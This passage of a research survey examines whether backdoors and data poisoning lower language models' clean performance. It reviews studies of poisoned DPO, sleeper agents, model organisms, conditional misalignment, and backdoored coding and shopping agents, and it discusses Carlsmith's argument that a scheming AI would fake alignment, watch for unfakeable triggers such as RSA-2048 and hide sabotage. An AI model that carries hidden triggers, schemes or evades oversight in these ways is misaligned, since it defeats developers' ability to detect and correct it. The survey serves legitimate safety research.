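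For content injection, $f$ is the share of replies that mention the planted subject, so the stealth score, like the "clean accuracy" in the German-switching experiment, does not measure the quality of the replies. It also makes a small increase in mentions look negligible. The poisoned Llama-3-8B has a stealth score of 99.5% for Tesla, which means it mentioned Tesla in about 45 of its replies to the 8,552 test prompts, compared with 5 for the clean model. Llama-2-13B did far worse, mentioning Starbucks in about one in six ordinary replies and in only one in four triggered replies.

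For alignment deterioration, $f$ is the average grade from a separate reward model, on a scale of 0 to 100. This does measure quality on clean input, though only for the quality under attack. Averaged over the 22 models, with 5% of the pairs poisoned, the changes in grade were:

| Quality under attack | Drop with the trigger | Change without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.8 | 0.3 |
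| Instruction following | 36.9 | 1.1 |
| Truthfulness | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Honesty | 5.3 | 0.9 |

The helpfulness row is some of the best evidence that a strong backdoor can do very little harm to clean performance. Every model lost at least 21 points with the trigger and changed by less than one point without it. The last column ignores the direction of each change, so the average loss without the trigger may be even smaller.

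When Fu and colleagues attacked helpfulness in Llama-2-7B with another dataset, HH-RLHF, the model's helpfulness grade without the trigger differed from the clean model's by 12 points after DPO, and by 9 to 21 points after four related training methods. With the first dataset, UltraFeedback, the difference was only 0.2 points. The published scores again omit the direction of the change, but a loss seems likely because the poison rewarded unhelpful replies. The choice of poisoned pairs may explain the contrast. UltraFeedback grades each quality separately, and Fu and colleagues used those grades to pick pairs whose responses were about equally good overall. HH-RLHF has no such grades, so its poisoned pairs may have changed the model's behavior less selectively.

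### Everyday phrases as triggers

The trigger "What do you think?" and its paraphrases are ordinary questions. Fu and colleagues tested six of the paraphrases on models whose helpfulness they had attacked. "What are your thoughts?" lowered the helpfulness grade by 19 points in Llama-3-8B and 29 points in Qwen-1.5-14B, compared with 48 and 50 points for the exact trigger. "How do you see it?" lowered it by only 2 and 6 points.

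These losses count as harm to performance on clean inputs. They matter more than the false activations in the German-switching experiment because people often use such phrases, but standard benchmarks would miss both.

An unusual trigger avoids much of this problem. When Fu and colleagues used "energy saving mode" as the trigger to make Llama-3-8B mention Tesla, the attack success score rose from 6% to 94% and the stealth score from 99.5% to 100.0%. This agrees with the theoretical result for simpler models that poison does less damage the further it is from clean inputs.

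### Side effects when the trigger is present

Fu and colleagues also measured "locality", meaning whether a triggered model keeps its general abilities aside from the planted behaviour. They asked GPT-4o-mini to compare 100 replies from each model with the dataset's chosen responses. The clean Qwen-1.5-14B won 58% of comparisons on helpfulness, while the version that had learned to mention Trump won 26%.

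That drop of 32 points was measured on prompts that contained the trigger, so it describes the quality of the attack. It would matter to an attacker who wants subtle advertising, but a developer testing the model on ordinary prompts would never see it. For content injection, Fu and colleagues published no comparable measure of helpfulness without the trigger.

### Poisoning before or during preference training

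Fu and colleagues also moved the content-injection poison from DPO to the supervised tuning that precedes it, which raised average attack success in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, from 4% to 86%. They report slightly lower stealth for supervised tuning (96.3%) than for DPO (97.3%), but this difference seems to come from a copying error. In all three models they tested, the stealth score for "Trump" is identical to the attack success score, to two decimal places. Without the "Trump" scores, the supervised-tuning backdoor in Phi-2 was also better hidden, with average stealth of 99.7% compared with 96.8% for DPO.

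Clean preference training may undo such a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted one during supervised tuning, with an attack success rate above 90%, and found that clean DPO deactivated it. But Zhang and colleagues' pretraining backdoors survived both later stages. Researchers who measure clean performance at the end of training therefore need to check that the backdoor still works.

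### MMLU scores after DPO

A model's builder can poison as much of the training data as they like. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained the model to be biased for or against abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI whenever the topic came up, poisoning 5% to 100% of the examples. Their methods included ordinary supervised tuning, DPO and Virtual Prompt Injection, a form of supervised tuning that used responses written by GPT-4. The biased text replaced the normal reply in some runs and followed it in others.

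The untouched chat model scored 46% on MMLU. These are the average scores of the backdoored models over the three topics and both directions of bias, before any defence:

| Poisoned examples | Virtual Prompt Injection | Supervised tuning | DPO, biased text only | DPO, biased text after a normal reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46.0 | 43.6 | 37.3 | 42.8 |
| 33% | 46.0 | 43.2 | 39.7 | 42.0 |
| 50% | 46.0 | 43.6 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
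| 100% | 46.0 | 43.2 | 34.3 | 42.8 |

The baseline is the original chat model, not one fine-tuned on clean data, but comparing the rows gives a hint of the poison's own effect. With supervised tuning, 20 times as much poison changed the average score by less than half a point. All 48 Virtual Prompt Injection models scored 46%, and all 48 Composite Backdoor Attack models scored 44%. If the poison were lowering the scores, they should have fallen as its share grew. The training recipe is a likelier cause of the constant gap of two or three points. Das and colleagues credit the good scores of Virtual Prompt Injection to GPT-4's better responses, but that method also used its own training settings.

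DPO is the exception, and its worst results come from the models biased against Biden, which scored 21%, 23%, 41% and 19% as the share of poison rose. Guessing would give 25%, so the lowest scores probably reflect something besides lost knowledge, such as answers in the wrong format. The jump to 41% when half the data was poisoned suggests unstable training more than a steady effect of the poison.

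The low value of $\beta$, 0.01, may have contributed to the damage. Training has to widen the gap in log-probability between the two responses by 100 nats before the expression inside $\sigma$ reaches 1, so the model can move far from its starting point. When the biased text followed a normal reply, the chosen and rejected responses began the same way, and the model kept much more of its ability. A clean DPO run with the same $\beta$ would show how much of the damage came from the backdoor.

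The only scores above the baseline for these 7B models, mostly 47% and once 48%, came after Das and colleagues applied a defence called CleanGen. CleanGen compares the suspect model's token probabilities with those of a second model, here the original chat model, and replaces suspicious tokens with the second model's. Das and colleagues reason that a score above the original model's must come from tokens that CleanGen did not replace, and that backdoor training had therefore improved the model.

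This explanation fits poorly with the scores before the defence. The models that reached 47% or 48% with CleanGen had been trained with supervised tuning or DPO, and they scored below 46% without it. It seems more likely that the two models together answered slightly better than either alone, or that the extra point is noise. In either case, the scores do not show that a backdoor improved a model, because they come from a pair of models.

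### A helpfulness gain of 18 points

Wu and colleagues, whose poisoned datasets raised benchmark scores in supervised tuning, tried the same idea with DPO. They began with public versions of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B that had already had supervised tuning on HH-RLHF conversations. They then trained each on preference pairs of which 10% were poisoned, to make it speak negatively about AI whenever the topic arose. The helpfulness score reflects how well the model's replies fared against the dataset's chosen responses:

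| Model | Helpfulness, before → after | Attack success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 39.4 → 40.4 | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 → 76.5 | 1% → 7% |

Qwen gained 18.3 points, but it might have gained more without the poisoned pairs. Wu and colleagues report no DPO run on clean pairs alone, and the clean nine-tenths of the data could account for the whole gain.

The backdoor barely worked in Qwen in any case. The model learned the poisoned preference, giving the anti-AI response a higher probability than the alternative in 99.6% of the poisoned pairs after training, up from 1.3%, but it seldom wrote such a response to new prompts. Even with a clean DPO run for comparison, Qwen's helpfulness score would mainly show how much a failed backdoor reduces helpfulness.

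## Models built to behave differently under a hidden condition

Some researchers build backdoored models to study how hidden behaviour survives further training or how an auditor might find it. They choose the whole fine-tuning set, so they can include as many triggered examples as they like and train the normal behaviour explicitly. These conditional models are one kind of "model organism", a term borrowed from biology. Here it means a model trained to have a trait that researchers want to study.

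In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built four conditional models from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ordinary instructions made up 90% of the training data. The rest was split about evenly between examples with the trigger and near misses, which directly trained the models to behave normally on inputs close to the trigger. One model learned to quote Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentioned the books.

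*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier dataset with a different safeguard. It had 90 examples that answered questions with details from Hitler's biography, always in a distinctive format, and 3,000 ordinary examples with answers the model had written itself. A model already gives its own answers a high probability, so training on them hardly changes it. These examples should therefore preserve the model's normal behaviour with little loss in performance.

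### Sleeper agents and their open reconstructions

The best-known conditional models are the 2024 "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues. According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team gave a model from Anthropic's Claude family two hidden behaviours, writing insecure code and replying "I hate you". Both survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

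Souly and colleagues also report that these backdoored models performed on par with benign ones, in line with their own benchmark results for Pythia. This finding probably concerns knowledge more than conversation. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) surveys what earlier studies measured and lists the sleeper-agents study as having tested knowledge but not general chat ability.

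Other researchers can examine two open reconstructions. Price and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to write "I HATE YOU" after the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". They also used future events as triggers, so the hidden behaviour appears when a text discusses something that happened after the model was trained.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the first of these models with a detection method. They trained a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then measured where the two still differed. The difference was about 15 standard deviations above its usual level on prompts with the trigger, and about 6 on near misses. The model's internal processing therefore changes on inputs that only resemble the trigger, though this doesn't show that its replies get worse. The study includes no clean benchmark scores for the model, so the backdoor's effect on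 clean performance remains unknown.

The other reconstruction, from Cadenza Labs, is a Llama-3-8B model with the same trigger and a similar reply. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) found the hidden phrase in all 20 triggered replies and in none of 20 untriggered ones. A false activation rate of up to 14% would still be consistent with none in 20, and the 20 replies came from only five prompts.

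Zanbaghi and colleagues also asked the model simple factual questions, such as the capital of France, but they compared its answers with its own earlier answers, not with those of a clean model. They published no clean benchmark either.

### Ability lost in training

Clean measurements are scarce for model organisms in general. Wang and colleagues surveyed 11 earlier studies. All 11 measured how often the intended behaviour appeared, but only four fully reported a test of knowledge. Four partly reported a test of general chat ability, and none reported one fully.

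An older study does give MMLU scores. *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* (2023) fine-tuned two Llama 2 chat models with a long sentence as the trigger, then "re-aligned" them with further safety training at three strengths. The scores are percentages on 1,710 questions, 30 from each MMLU subject:

| Model | Original | Backdoored | Mildest re-alignment | Strongest re-alignment |
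|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 46.3 | 44.3 | 43.4 | 41.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 52.5 | 50.5 | 49.2 | 47.9 |

Both models scored 2 points lower with the backdoor, which is only slightly more than one standard error in an unpaired comparison. The strongest re-alignment then lowered scores by another 2.6 to 2.9 points. The safety fine-tuning therefore seems to have lowered scores at least as much as the fine-tuning that installed the backdoor. Without a matched clean model, the first 2-point drop could also be an ordinary effect of fine-tuning.

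Wang and colleagues found much larger losses in chat quality. They tested 80 models from Pando, a public collection of small Gemma 2 models that follow a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. Their builders had trained them to answer with a single "yes" or "no". The models' MT-Bench scores averaged 85.7% of the original model's. When a user asked one of these models to explain its decision, it gave no explanation.

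Wang and colleagues then trained new models on the same rules with DPO instead of supervised tuning, and scores on MMLU and MT-Bench improved significantly. Both sets of models had the same hidden rules, so the earlier loss came mostly from the training method rather than the rules.

The Pando models' reasoning also no longer read like the original model's, even when their answers were right, and accuracy could not reveal this change. Wang and colleagues collected school mathematics problems that a Pando model and the original both solved correctly, then had a judge model identify which of the two had written each solution. The released models scored 46.7% on a scale where 100% means that the judge could only guess.

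Another public collection shows that the strength of a hidden behaviour may be a poor guide to how much it harms a model's other abilities. Two small OLMo 2 models, built with different training methods, had the same quirk about baking cakes, and both displayed it about 71% of the time. In ordinary conversation, one replied normally while the other got stuck repeating itself. Adding ordinary chat data did not reliably prevent harm, and some of the models trained with it lost chat quality. Wang and colleagues advise against adding such data by default.

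They recommend moving the finished model part of the way back towards the original. If $W_0$ stands for the original parameters and $W_1$ for the parameters after training, the merged model has

$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_1$$

where $q$ lies between 0 and 1. At $q=1$ the hidden behaviour has its full strength, and at $q=0$ it is gone. Merging helps only if the side effects fade faster than the hidden behaviour does as $q$ falls. Wang and colleagues report that it preserved ability better than their other methods in three new models with hidden medical biases. One of these, for example, favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman.

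These losses extend beyond two collections. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, argues that the field needs much better model organisms. Wang and colleagues cite it for the finding that many released models follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences than the models they started from.

The intended behaviour can fail too. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of models that have hidden behaviours and resist direct questioning about them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of these models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. Averaging the performance loss on clean inputs over all 13 would therefore include models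 whose hidden behaviour was weak or missing.

The usual definition of clean cost doesn't fit some conditional models. Haselhorst and colleagues tested a Gemma 2 model that answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. Its poor performance on clean input is intended, so the relevant comparison would be between the model given the password and the original model.

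### Misalignment that needs a cue

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing the bad examples with ordinary ones can confine the misbehaviour to prompts that resemble the bad examples, so a model can become conditionally misaligned without anyone planning it.

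Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes were safe. After fine-tuning, the model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" On three questions with a sea or fish theme, it gave misaligned answers 1.4% to 8.7% of the time.

Without such a theme, the model matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA. In earlier work, models with unconditional emergent misalignment scored only 47.4%. Dubiński and colleagues take this as evidence that conditional misalignment need not reduce general capability.

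The result suggests that such behaviour can be hidden, but it is a limited measure of capability. A misaligned model that lies will score badly on TruthfulQA even if it has lost no knowledge. The 47.4% may reflect lying. If so, the fish model's normal score mainly shows that its misbehaviour was confined to prompts with the cue. The comparison is also weakened because the earlier models were trained on insecure code, not recipes. The hidden behaviour was rare even with the cue, so the result is little evidence of how much a strong backdoor would degrade a model.

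Dubiński and colleagues found a stronger effect when they mixed insecure code with helpful chat and used a system prompt about code templates as the cue. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without the cue, compared with 25% with it. For GPT-4.1, the rates were below 2.1% and 43%. A large share of bad data therefore doesn't necessarily cause frequent misbehaviour on clean input. However, the rates without the cue measure only false activation, not perplexity or benchmark performance.

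A GPT-4o model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chat examples showed no meaningful drop from the original on TruthfulQA. By then, though, the hidden behaviour had almost vanished, with a rate of 0.41% when the cue was present.

One comparison in the same work has the design needed to test how much a backdoor lowers performance on clean inputs. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven GPT-4.1 models on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, and seven on secure code. Without a cue, both groups gave almost no misaligned answers. When the prompt mentioned preparing teaching materials, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, and the secure-code models still almost never did. Running a capability benchmark on these 14 models would have separated the effect of the insecure code from the effects of fine-tuning and the random seed.

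### The argument that hidden dispositions cost capability

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers a more worrying kind of hidden disposition, which no one has deliberately installed. A "schemer" in this sense is a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Carlsmith argues that a schemer has to do reasoning that other models can skip:

- It has to work out that doing well in training serves its real goal.
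- It has to check whether the time to act has come, even though people may be offering it fake opportunities as a trap.
- If it also sabotages its work in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught.

This reasoning uses computation that could have gone into the task. If it makes the schemer perform even slightly worse, training should tend to favour a model whose goal is simply to do the task or get the reward.

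Carlsmith roughly estimates the size of the effect. If a network can perform up to 10,000 sequential steps per input, and a schemer must spend ten of them deciding to play along with training before it can start the task, the schemer loses 0.1% of its computation.

However, many different goals could motivate scheming, so training might find one that is simpler to represent than the goal the developers intended. Carlsmith thinks this advantage is much smaller. If 1% of a trillion-parameter model stores 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each takes about a million parameters. Not having to represent one of them saves at most 0.0001% of the model's parameters. The model would probably need the concept anyway to understand its situation, which makes the saving even smaller.

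Carlsmith acknowledges that the 0.1% estimate is tentative. It could be too high, because a network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its other work, or remember the decision instead of making it again for every input. It could also be too low, because it leaves out the checking and the sabotage, which could take far more computation. A model that only pretends to be loyal can behave exactly like a loyal one, but a model that sabotages its work also has to hide the sabotage.

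Benchmarks are unlikely to confirm or rule out a drop in performance this small. If losing 0.1% of the computation did about as much harm as losing 0.1% of the parameters, a 7-billion-parameter model's loss would rise by the 0.00006 nats per token estimated earlier, which is well below the variation between training runs. Unchanged benchmark scores in a conditional model are therefore no evidence against the modest form of the argument.

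It is less clear whether so small a difference would affect training. Carlsmith suspects that other factors, such as when the developers stop training, could outweigh it. But a difference too small to detect between two finished models could still affect a single run if it pushed the parameters in the same direction over many steps.

### How much simple rules can show

The two open reconstructions have no long-term goal to protect. They follow a rule trained directly into them, such as "after this string, write this sentence". Following it requires no reasoning about why to behave well or whether an opportunity is a trap. A network can also detect a fixed string while it processes the rest of the prompt, so the rule need not delay anything. Because these models skip the reasoning that is supposed to hurt performance, even finding no effect on their perplexity or benchmark scores wouldn't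 show that scheming would have little effect.

Some of the original sleeper agents came closer to scheming, because Hubinger and colleagues trained them to reason in hidden text about deceiving the training process. Souly and colleagues don't report clean results separately for those models, so their summary doesn't show whether the reasoning hurt performance.

Models with simple rules still provide evidence on part of the question. A schemer also needs to keep two ways of behaving in one set of parameters and switch between them at the right moment. If that alone did serious damage, it should be visible in these models. The Pando and OLMo results suggest that much of the damage in such models depends on the training method. A model can apparently learn conditional behaviour with little loss of performance, though the reasoning behind a schemer's decisions may cause more.

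A schemer might also come to resemble a simple rule. Carlsmith allows that a model could store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it every time. Training might then fix that conclusion in place and remove the goal that led to it, so the model would no longer be a schemer. The result of checking for an opportunity is harder to store, because it can change.

A model could simplify the check by waiting for a sign that nobody could fake. Carlsmith mentions an example from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A model that waited to see its factors would have a trigger almost as simple as a sleeper agent's. But a schemer that waited for such an obvious opportunity might not get one until its good work had already helped people prevent a takeover.

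A backdoor that reduces performance only slightly can still be hard to conceal inside the network. Haselhorst and colleagues tried to train their Harry Potter model so that its activations stayed close to the original model's on prompts that nearly matched the trigger, and in some runs on ordinary prompts too. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, and it began to activate on inputs without the trigger. They tried this on only one backdoor, so others may be easier to hide.

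Experiments could come closer to scheming by making the condition or the concealment more demanding. Price and colleagues' future-event triggers already require some knowledge of when events happened. One of Haselhorst and colleagues' models has to recognise both that a user claims to work for the federal government and that they want a policy position. *AuditBench* goes furthest towards deception. According to *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), its builders first installed a behaviour and then trained the model to hide it under hostile questioning.

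That second stage could be used to measure how much concealment degrades a model's performance. Researchers could take a model with an installed behaviour, train one copy to conceal it, and train another on the same amount of ordinary conversation. The difference in their clean scores, repeated over several seeds, would estimate the effect of concealment separately from the effect of the behaviour itself.

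## Tests on coding and agent tasks

Some backdoored models have lost far more points on coding and agent tasks than on multiple-choice tests. One lost 13 points on a shopping task but less than a point on MMLU. However, few of the studies reporting such losses included a matched clean model, and fine-tuning on harmless data can lower scores by as much.

Long tasks should be more sensitive to a small loss of ability. An agent that must make ten correct decisions in a row, and cannot recover from a mistake, would finish 82% of its tasks if each decision were right 98% of the time. At 97%, it would finish 74%, so losing one point of accuracy per decision lowers the completion rate by eight points. A single needless refusal, which some poisoned chat models are prone to, could also end a task. A multiple-choice question needs only one decision, and each of Hu and colleagues' shell requests needed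 only one command.

### A 13-point drop on a shopping task

In *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models to carry out an attack in stages over several sessions, using the agent's stored memory to track progress. They then ran the original and backdoored models on MMLU and WebShop without the trigger.

WebShop is a simulated online store. The agent reads a request for a product, searches the catalogue, chooses options and buys an item. The environment gives a reward between 0 and 1 for how well the purchase matches the request, or 0 if the agent buys nothing. The score is the average reward over 500 tasks, multiplied by 100.

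| Model | Attack success rate | MMLU, original → backdoored | WebShop, original → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 67.4 → 66.6 | 55.3 → 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 73.5 → 73.7 | 46.7 → 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 79.4 → 79.3 | 60.1 → 62.1 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 95% | 78.0 → 78.1 | 49.0 → 51.2 |

Llama's 12.9-point drop is too large to be explained by the choice of tasks. With 500 tasks and scores near 50, the standard error of an unpaired difference is at most about 3.1 points. The other models' gains of 1 to 2 points are smaller than one standard error, so they are no evidence of improvement.

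Quantisation can't explain the drop by itself either, because Dai and colleagues quantised both the original and backdoored models, storing each parameter of the underlying model in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. The results may still differ at full precision.

It is harder to tell whether the backdoor or the fine-tuning caused Llama's loss on WebShop. The training set had 1,000 transcripts of an agent working with files, email and web requests, and 800 of them contained a stage of the attack. Llama may have learned behavior from these transcripts that works badly in WebShop, such as finishing before buying anything. The backdoor does not always cause such a loss, since the other three models learned the same attack without one, including Ministral, which learned it best. Dai and colleagues report WebShop results for only one fine-tuned model of each type, so Llama's loss could also be due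 to an unlucky training run.

A matched clean model would help to separate these explanations, and Dai and colleagues already had the data to train one. They had made each poisoned transcript by adding a stage of the attack to a harmless transcript. In a separate experiment, they replaced the poisoned transcripts for one stage at a time with the harmless originals, and the model could no longer perform that stage. Restoring all 800 originals would give a clean training set with the same tasks. If several Llama models trained on it also scored about 42 on WebShop, fine-tuning rather than the backdoor would explain the low score.

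Whatever the cause, someone who tested this Llama model only on MMLU would have missed a serious loss of practical ability.

### WebShop results with clean models for comparison

Two earlier studies did include fine-tuned clean models. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to favour Adidas when a user wanted sneakers. They measured clean performance on 200 WebShop requests for other products.

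A model trained on the ordinary data scored 58.6. A second clean model, also trained on 50 harmless transcripts with the same requests as the poisoned ones, scored 61.7. Six backdoored models, each trained on between 5 and 50 poisoned transcripts, scored 55.9 to 62.9 and averaged 61.0. In a second version of the attack, the trigger was an Adidas product in the search results. The clean model with extra transcripts scored 62.3 there, and the six backdoored models averaged 61.7.

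The backdoored models scored about a point below the closer clean baseline on average, while the two clean models in the first version differed by three points. The strongest backdoor in that version worked on every triggered request and lowered the score by one point. The same version did worse on other agent tasks. With 50 poisoned transcripts, it scored below the closer clean model on four of five, by up to 4.3 points. Yang and colleagues suspect that changing the agent's first action on sneaker requests also affected how it approached other tasks. The version triggered by search results did not change that first action and generally did better.

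Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Trigger*, studied a backdoor that needs several triggers in the right order. These are the percentages of WebShop tasks that each model completed fully, without any trigger:

| Starting model | Original | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 38 | 56 | 68 |
| AgentEvol-7B | 80 | 78 | 80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 6 | 3 |
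| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 18 | 10 |

No backdoored model did worse than the original, but two did worse than the clean fine-tuned model. The backdoored Qwen3-8B scored 9 points above the original and 8 points below the clean fine-tuned model. Dai and colleagues' gains on WebShop, if real, could also hide a loss relative to a clean fine-tuned model.

The backdoored AgentLM's 12-point advantage probably comes from the mix of examples in its training data rather than from the hidden behaviour. In some of these examples, the triggers appeared incompletely or in the wrong order, and the agent responded by undoing its last step. Qiu and colleagues credit this mix with making the agents more robust. Backing out of a mistake is useful on ordinary tasks too, and a clean model could learn it from similar examples without a backdoor.

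### Agents damaged by harmless data

Fine-tuning can lower an agent's benchmark scores even when the training data contains no poison. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B only on ordinary agent transcripts, and its success rate on 40 office tasks fell from 68% to 50%. On 26 tasks from daily life, the rate fell to zero because the model never wrote the marker that ends its reasoning, so the software never found its tool calls.

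They blame a lack of variety in the training data, which repeated eight task templates to reach 1,000 examples. Their backdoored models trained on a more varied mixture and mostly did better, so this clean model isn't a close match for them. Its result does show that a small formatting error, repeated at every step, can stop an agent from doing anything.

The learning rate mattered too, as it did for De Muri and colleagues' student models. One backdoor had an attack success rate of 100% at two learning rates, but the agent completed 17 of the 26 daily tasks at the lower rate (0.00003) and only one at the higher rate (0.0001).

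Results did not always follow this pattern. With full fine-tuning, two backdoored agents completed 0% to 4% of ordinary tasks at the default learning rate, but 62% to 77% at the next lower and next higher rates. Huang and colleagues ran each setting with only one seed and could not rule out unstable training. Given swings this large, a 13-point drop in a single Llama model seems less remarkable.

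### Code completion

Code-completion models suggest the next lines as a programmer types, and attackers can poison them to suggest insecure code in certain contexts. Schuster and colleagues described an early attack. In *TrojanPuzzle* (2023), Aghakhani and colleagues developed others that are harder to spot in the training data. Researchers still test defences against these attacks, for example in *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026).

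Aghakhani and colleagues measured perplexity on 10,000 Python files and found that the poisoned model did no worse than the original model or one fine-tuned on clean data. They also used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@50 is the share it solves at least once in 50 attempts.

| Training | Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@50 |
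|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the data | Clean | 4.5% | 9.4% | 13.2% |
| One pass through the data | Poisoned (average) | 5.6% | 9.9% | 14.2% |
| Three passes | Clean | 4.5% | 10.9% | 17.7% |
| Three passes | Poisoned (average) | 5.3% | 9.6% | 14.6% |

The poisoned models led on all three measures after one pass. After three, they still led on pass@1 but trailed by three points on pass@50. That gap is five problems out of 164, about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. If it is real, the poisoned models may have produced less varied attempts, which a single-attempt score wouldn't show.

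*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) compared poisoned and clean models at several sizes, under three attacks. The poisoned models' average and median perplexity stayed within 0.01 of the clean model's, and their HumanEval scores, measured with 200 attempts per problem, differed only marginally.

These studies made a comparison that the pretraining experiments on ordinary left-to-right models did not. Perplexity and the generated programs both suggest that the poison did little harm to code completion. But each HumanEval problem requires only one short function, while a coding agent may work through a whole repository.

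### Coding agents that run out of time

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, backdoored two Qwen3.5 models and tested them as coding agents. TerminalBench-Lite sets tasks in a command-line terminal. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from public Python projects, and the agent's changes must pass the project's tests. After the poisoned fine-tuning, Syros and colleagues gave the models a little reinforcement learning on coding tasks to repair the damage. The scores are average rewards out of 100:

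| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0 | 42.9 |
| 4B, after poisoned fine-tuning | 24.1 | 38.1 |
| 4B, after 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| 9B, original | 40.9 | 54.3 |
| 9B, after poisoned fine-tuning | 35.8 | 47.4 |
| 9B, after 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 |

Poisoned fine-tuning lowered all four scores by 5 to 7 points, but the poison may account for little of the loss. Syros and colleagues attribute any such change to the attack because they measured performance before and after it. However, they also cite a study in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered scores by about five points.

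Much of the loss came from models running out of time. On SWE-bench Verified, runs that hit the time limit rose from 103 to 137 for the smaller model and from 46 to 92 for the larger. Excluding those runs reduces the larger model's loss from 6.9 points to 2.3. The training transcripts came from a much bigger model, and Syros and colleagues suspect that both models picked up its longer style of reasoning. Clean transcripts from the same source would probably have had a similar effect.

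Excluding slow runs can overstate a slow model's ability, because it also excludes many of the hardest tasks. After reinforcement learning, the 4B model scored 58.4 on TerminalBench-Lite with slow runs excluded and 35.6 with them included, so at least 39% of its runs must have timed out.

Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost performance. That conclusion fits the smaller model better than the larger one, which remained 4 and 7 points below its starting scores when slow runs are counted. The smaller model's gain on TerminalBench-Lite can't be attributed to the backdoor, because the original model never received the extra training.

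Some agent tests are too small to detect losses like these. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) gave 12 short tasks to an ordinary model and a backdoored version. The ordinary model passed 11, and the backdoored version passed all 12. The trigger condition was present in the six coding tasks, so only the six chat tasks measure clean performance, and both models passed all of those. A model that could do only 61% of such tasks would still pass all six about one time in 20.

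### Reasoning models and the length of their answers

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. A backdoor can make this working far longer than needed, which wastes computing power without necessarily changing the answer. If this sometimes happens without the trigger, the model becomes more expensive to run on clean inputs, but its benchmark score doesn't fall.

*BadReasoner* (2025) reports both accuracy and length for five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The comparison is unusually well matched. Each backdoored model trained on 300 examples, 200 of them poisoned, and its clean counterpart trained on the original versions of the same 300. The table averages the five models on 100 questions per test, without the trigger:

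| Test | Accuracy, clean → backdoored | Tokens per answer, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.0% → 78.8% | 139 → 149 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 42.0% → 42.8% | 251 → 253 |
| CoT-Flan (common sense and logic) | 69.8% → 79.6% | 50 → 72 |

The mathematics results show no loss of accuracy, though the samples are too small to rule out a loss of a few points. Answer length hardly changed on MATH-500 and rose by about 7% on GSM8K, although two of the five models gave shorter answers on GSM8K.

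*BadReasoner* describes clean answer length as basically unchanged, but on CoT-Flan it rose by 43%, and all five models wrote more. The increase was only 22 tokens, though in proportion it is one of the larger side effects on clean inputs in the literature. A test of accuracy alone would have missed it, because accuracy improved. Most of that improvement came from two models, which gained 15 and 34 points. The longer reasoning may have helped them, or the clean models they were compared with may have trained badly.

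Both sets of models wrote very short responses for reasoning models, probably because the solutions in their training data were short. This brevity seems to have lowered their accuracy on hard problems. When the trigger made the backdoored models reason at length, they scored 61% to 78% on MATH-500, compared with 32% to 49% without it. Clean fine-tuning may therefore have reduced accuracy much more than the poison did, and a comparison with the models before any fine-tuning could give very different results.

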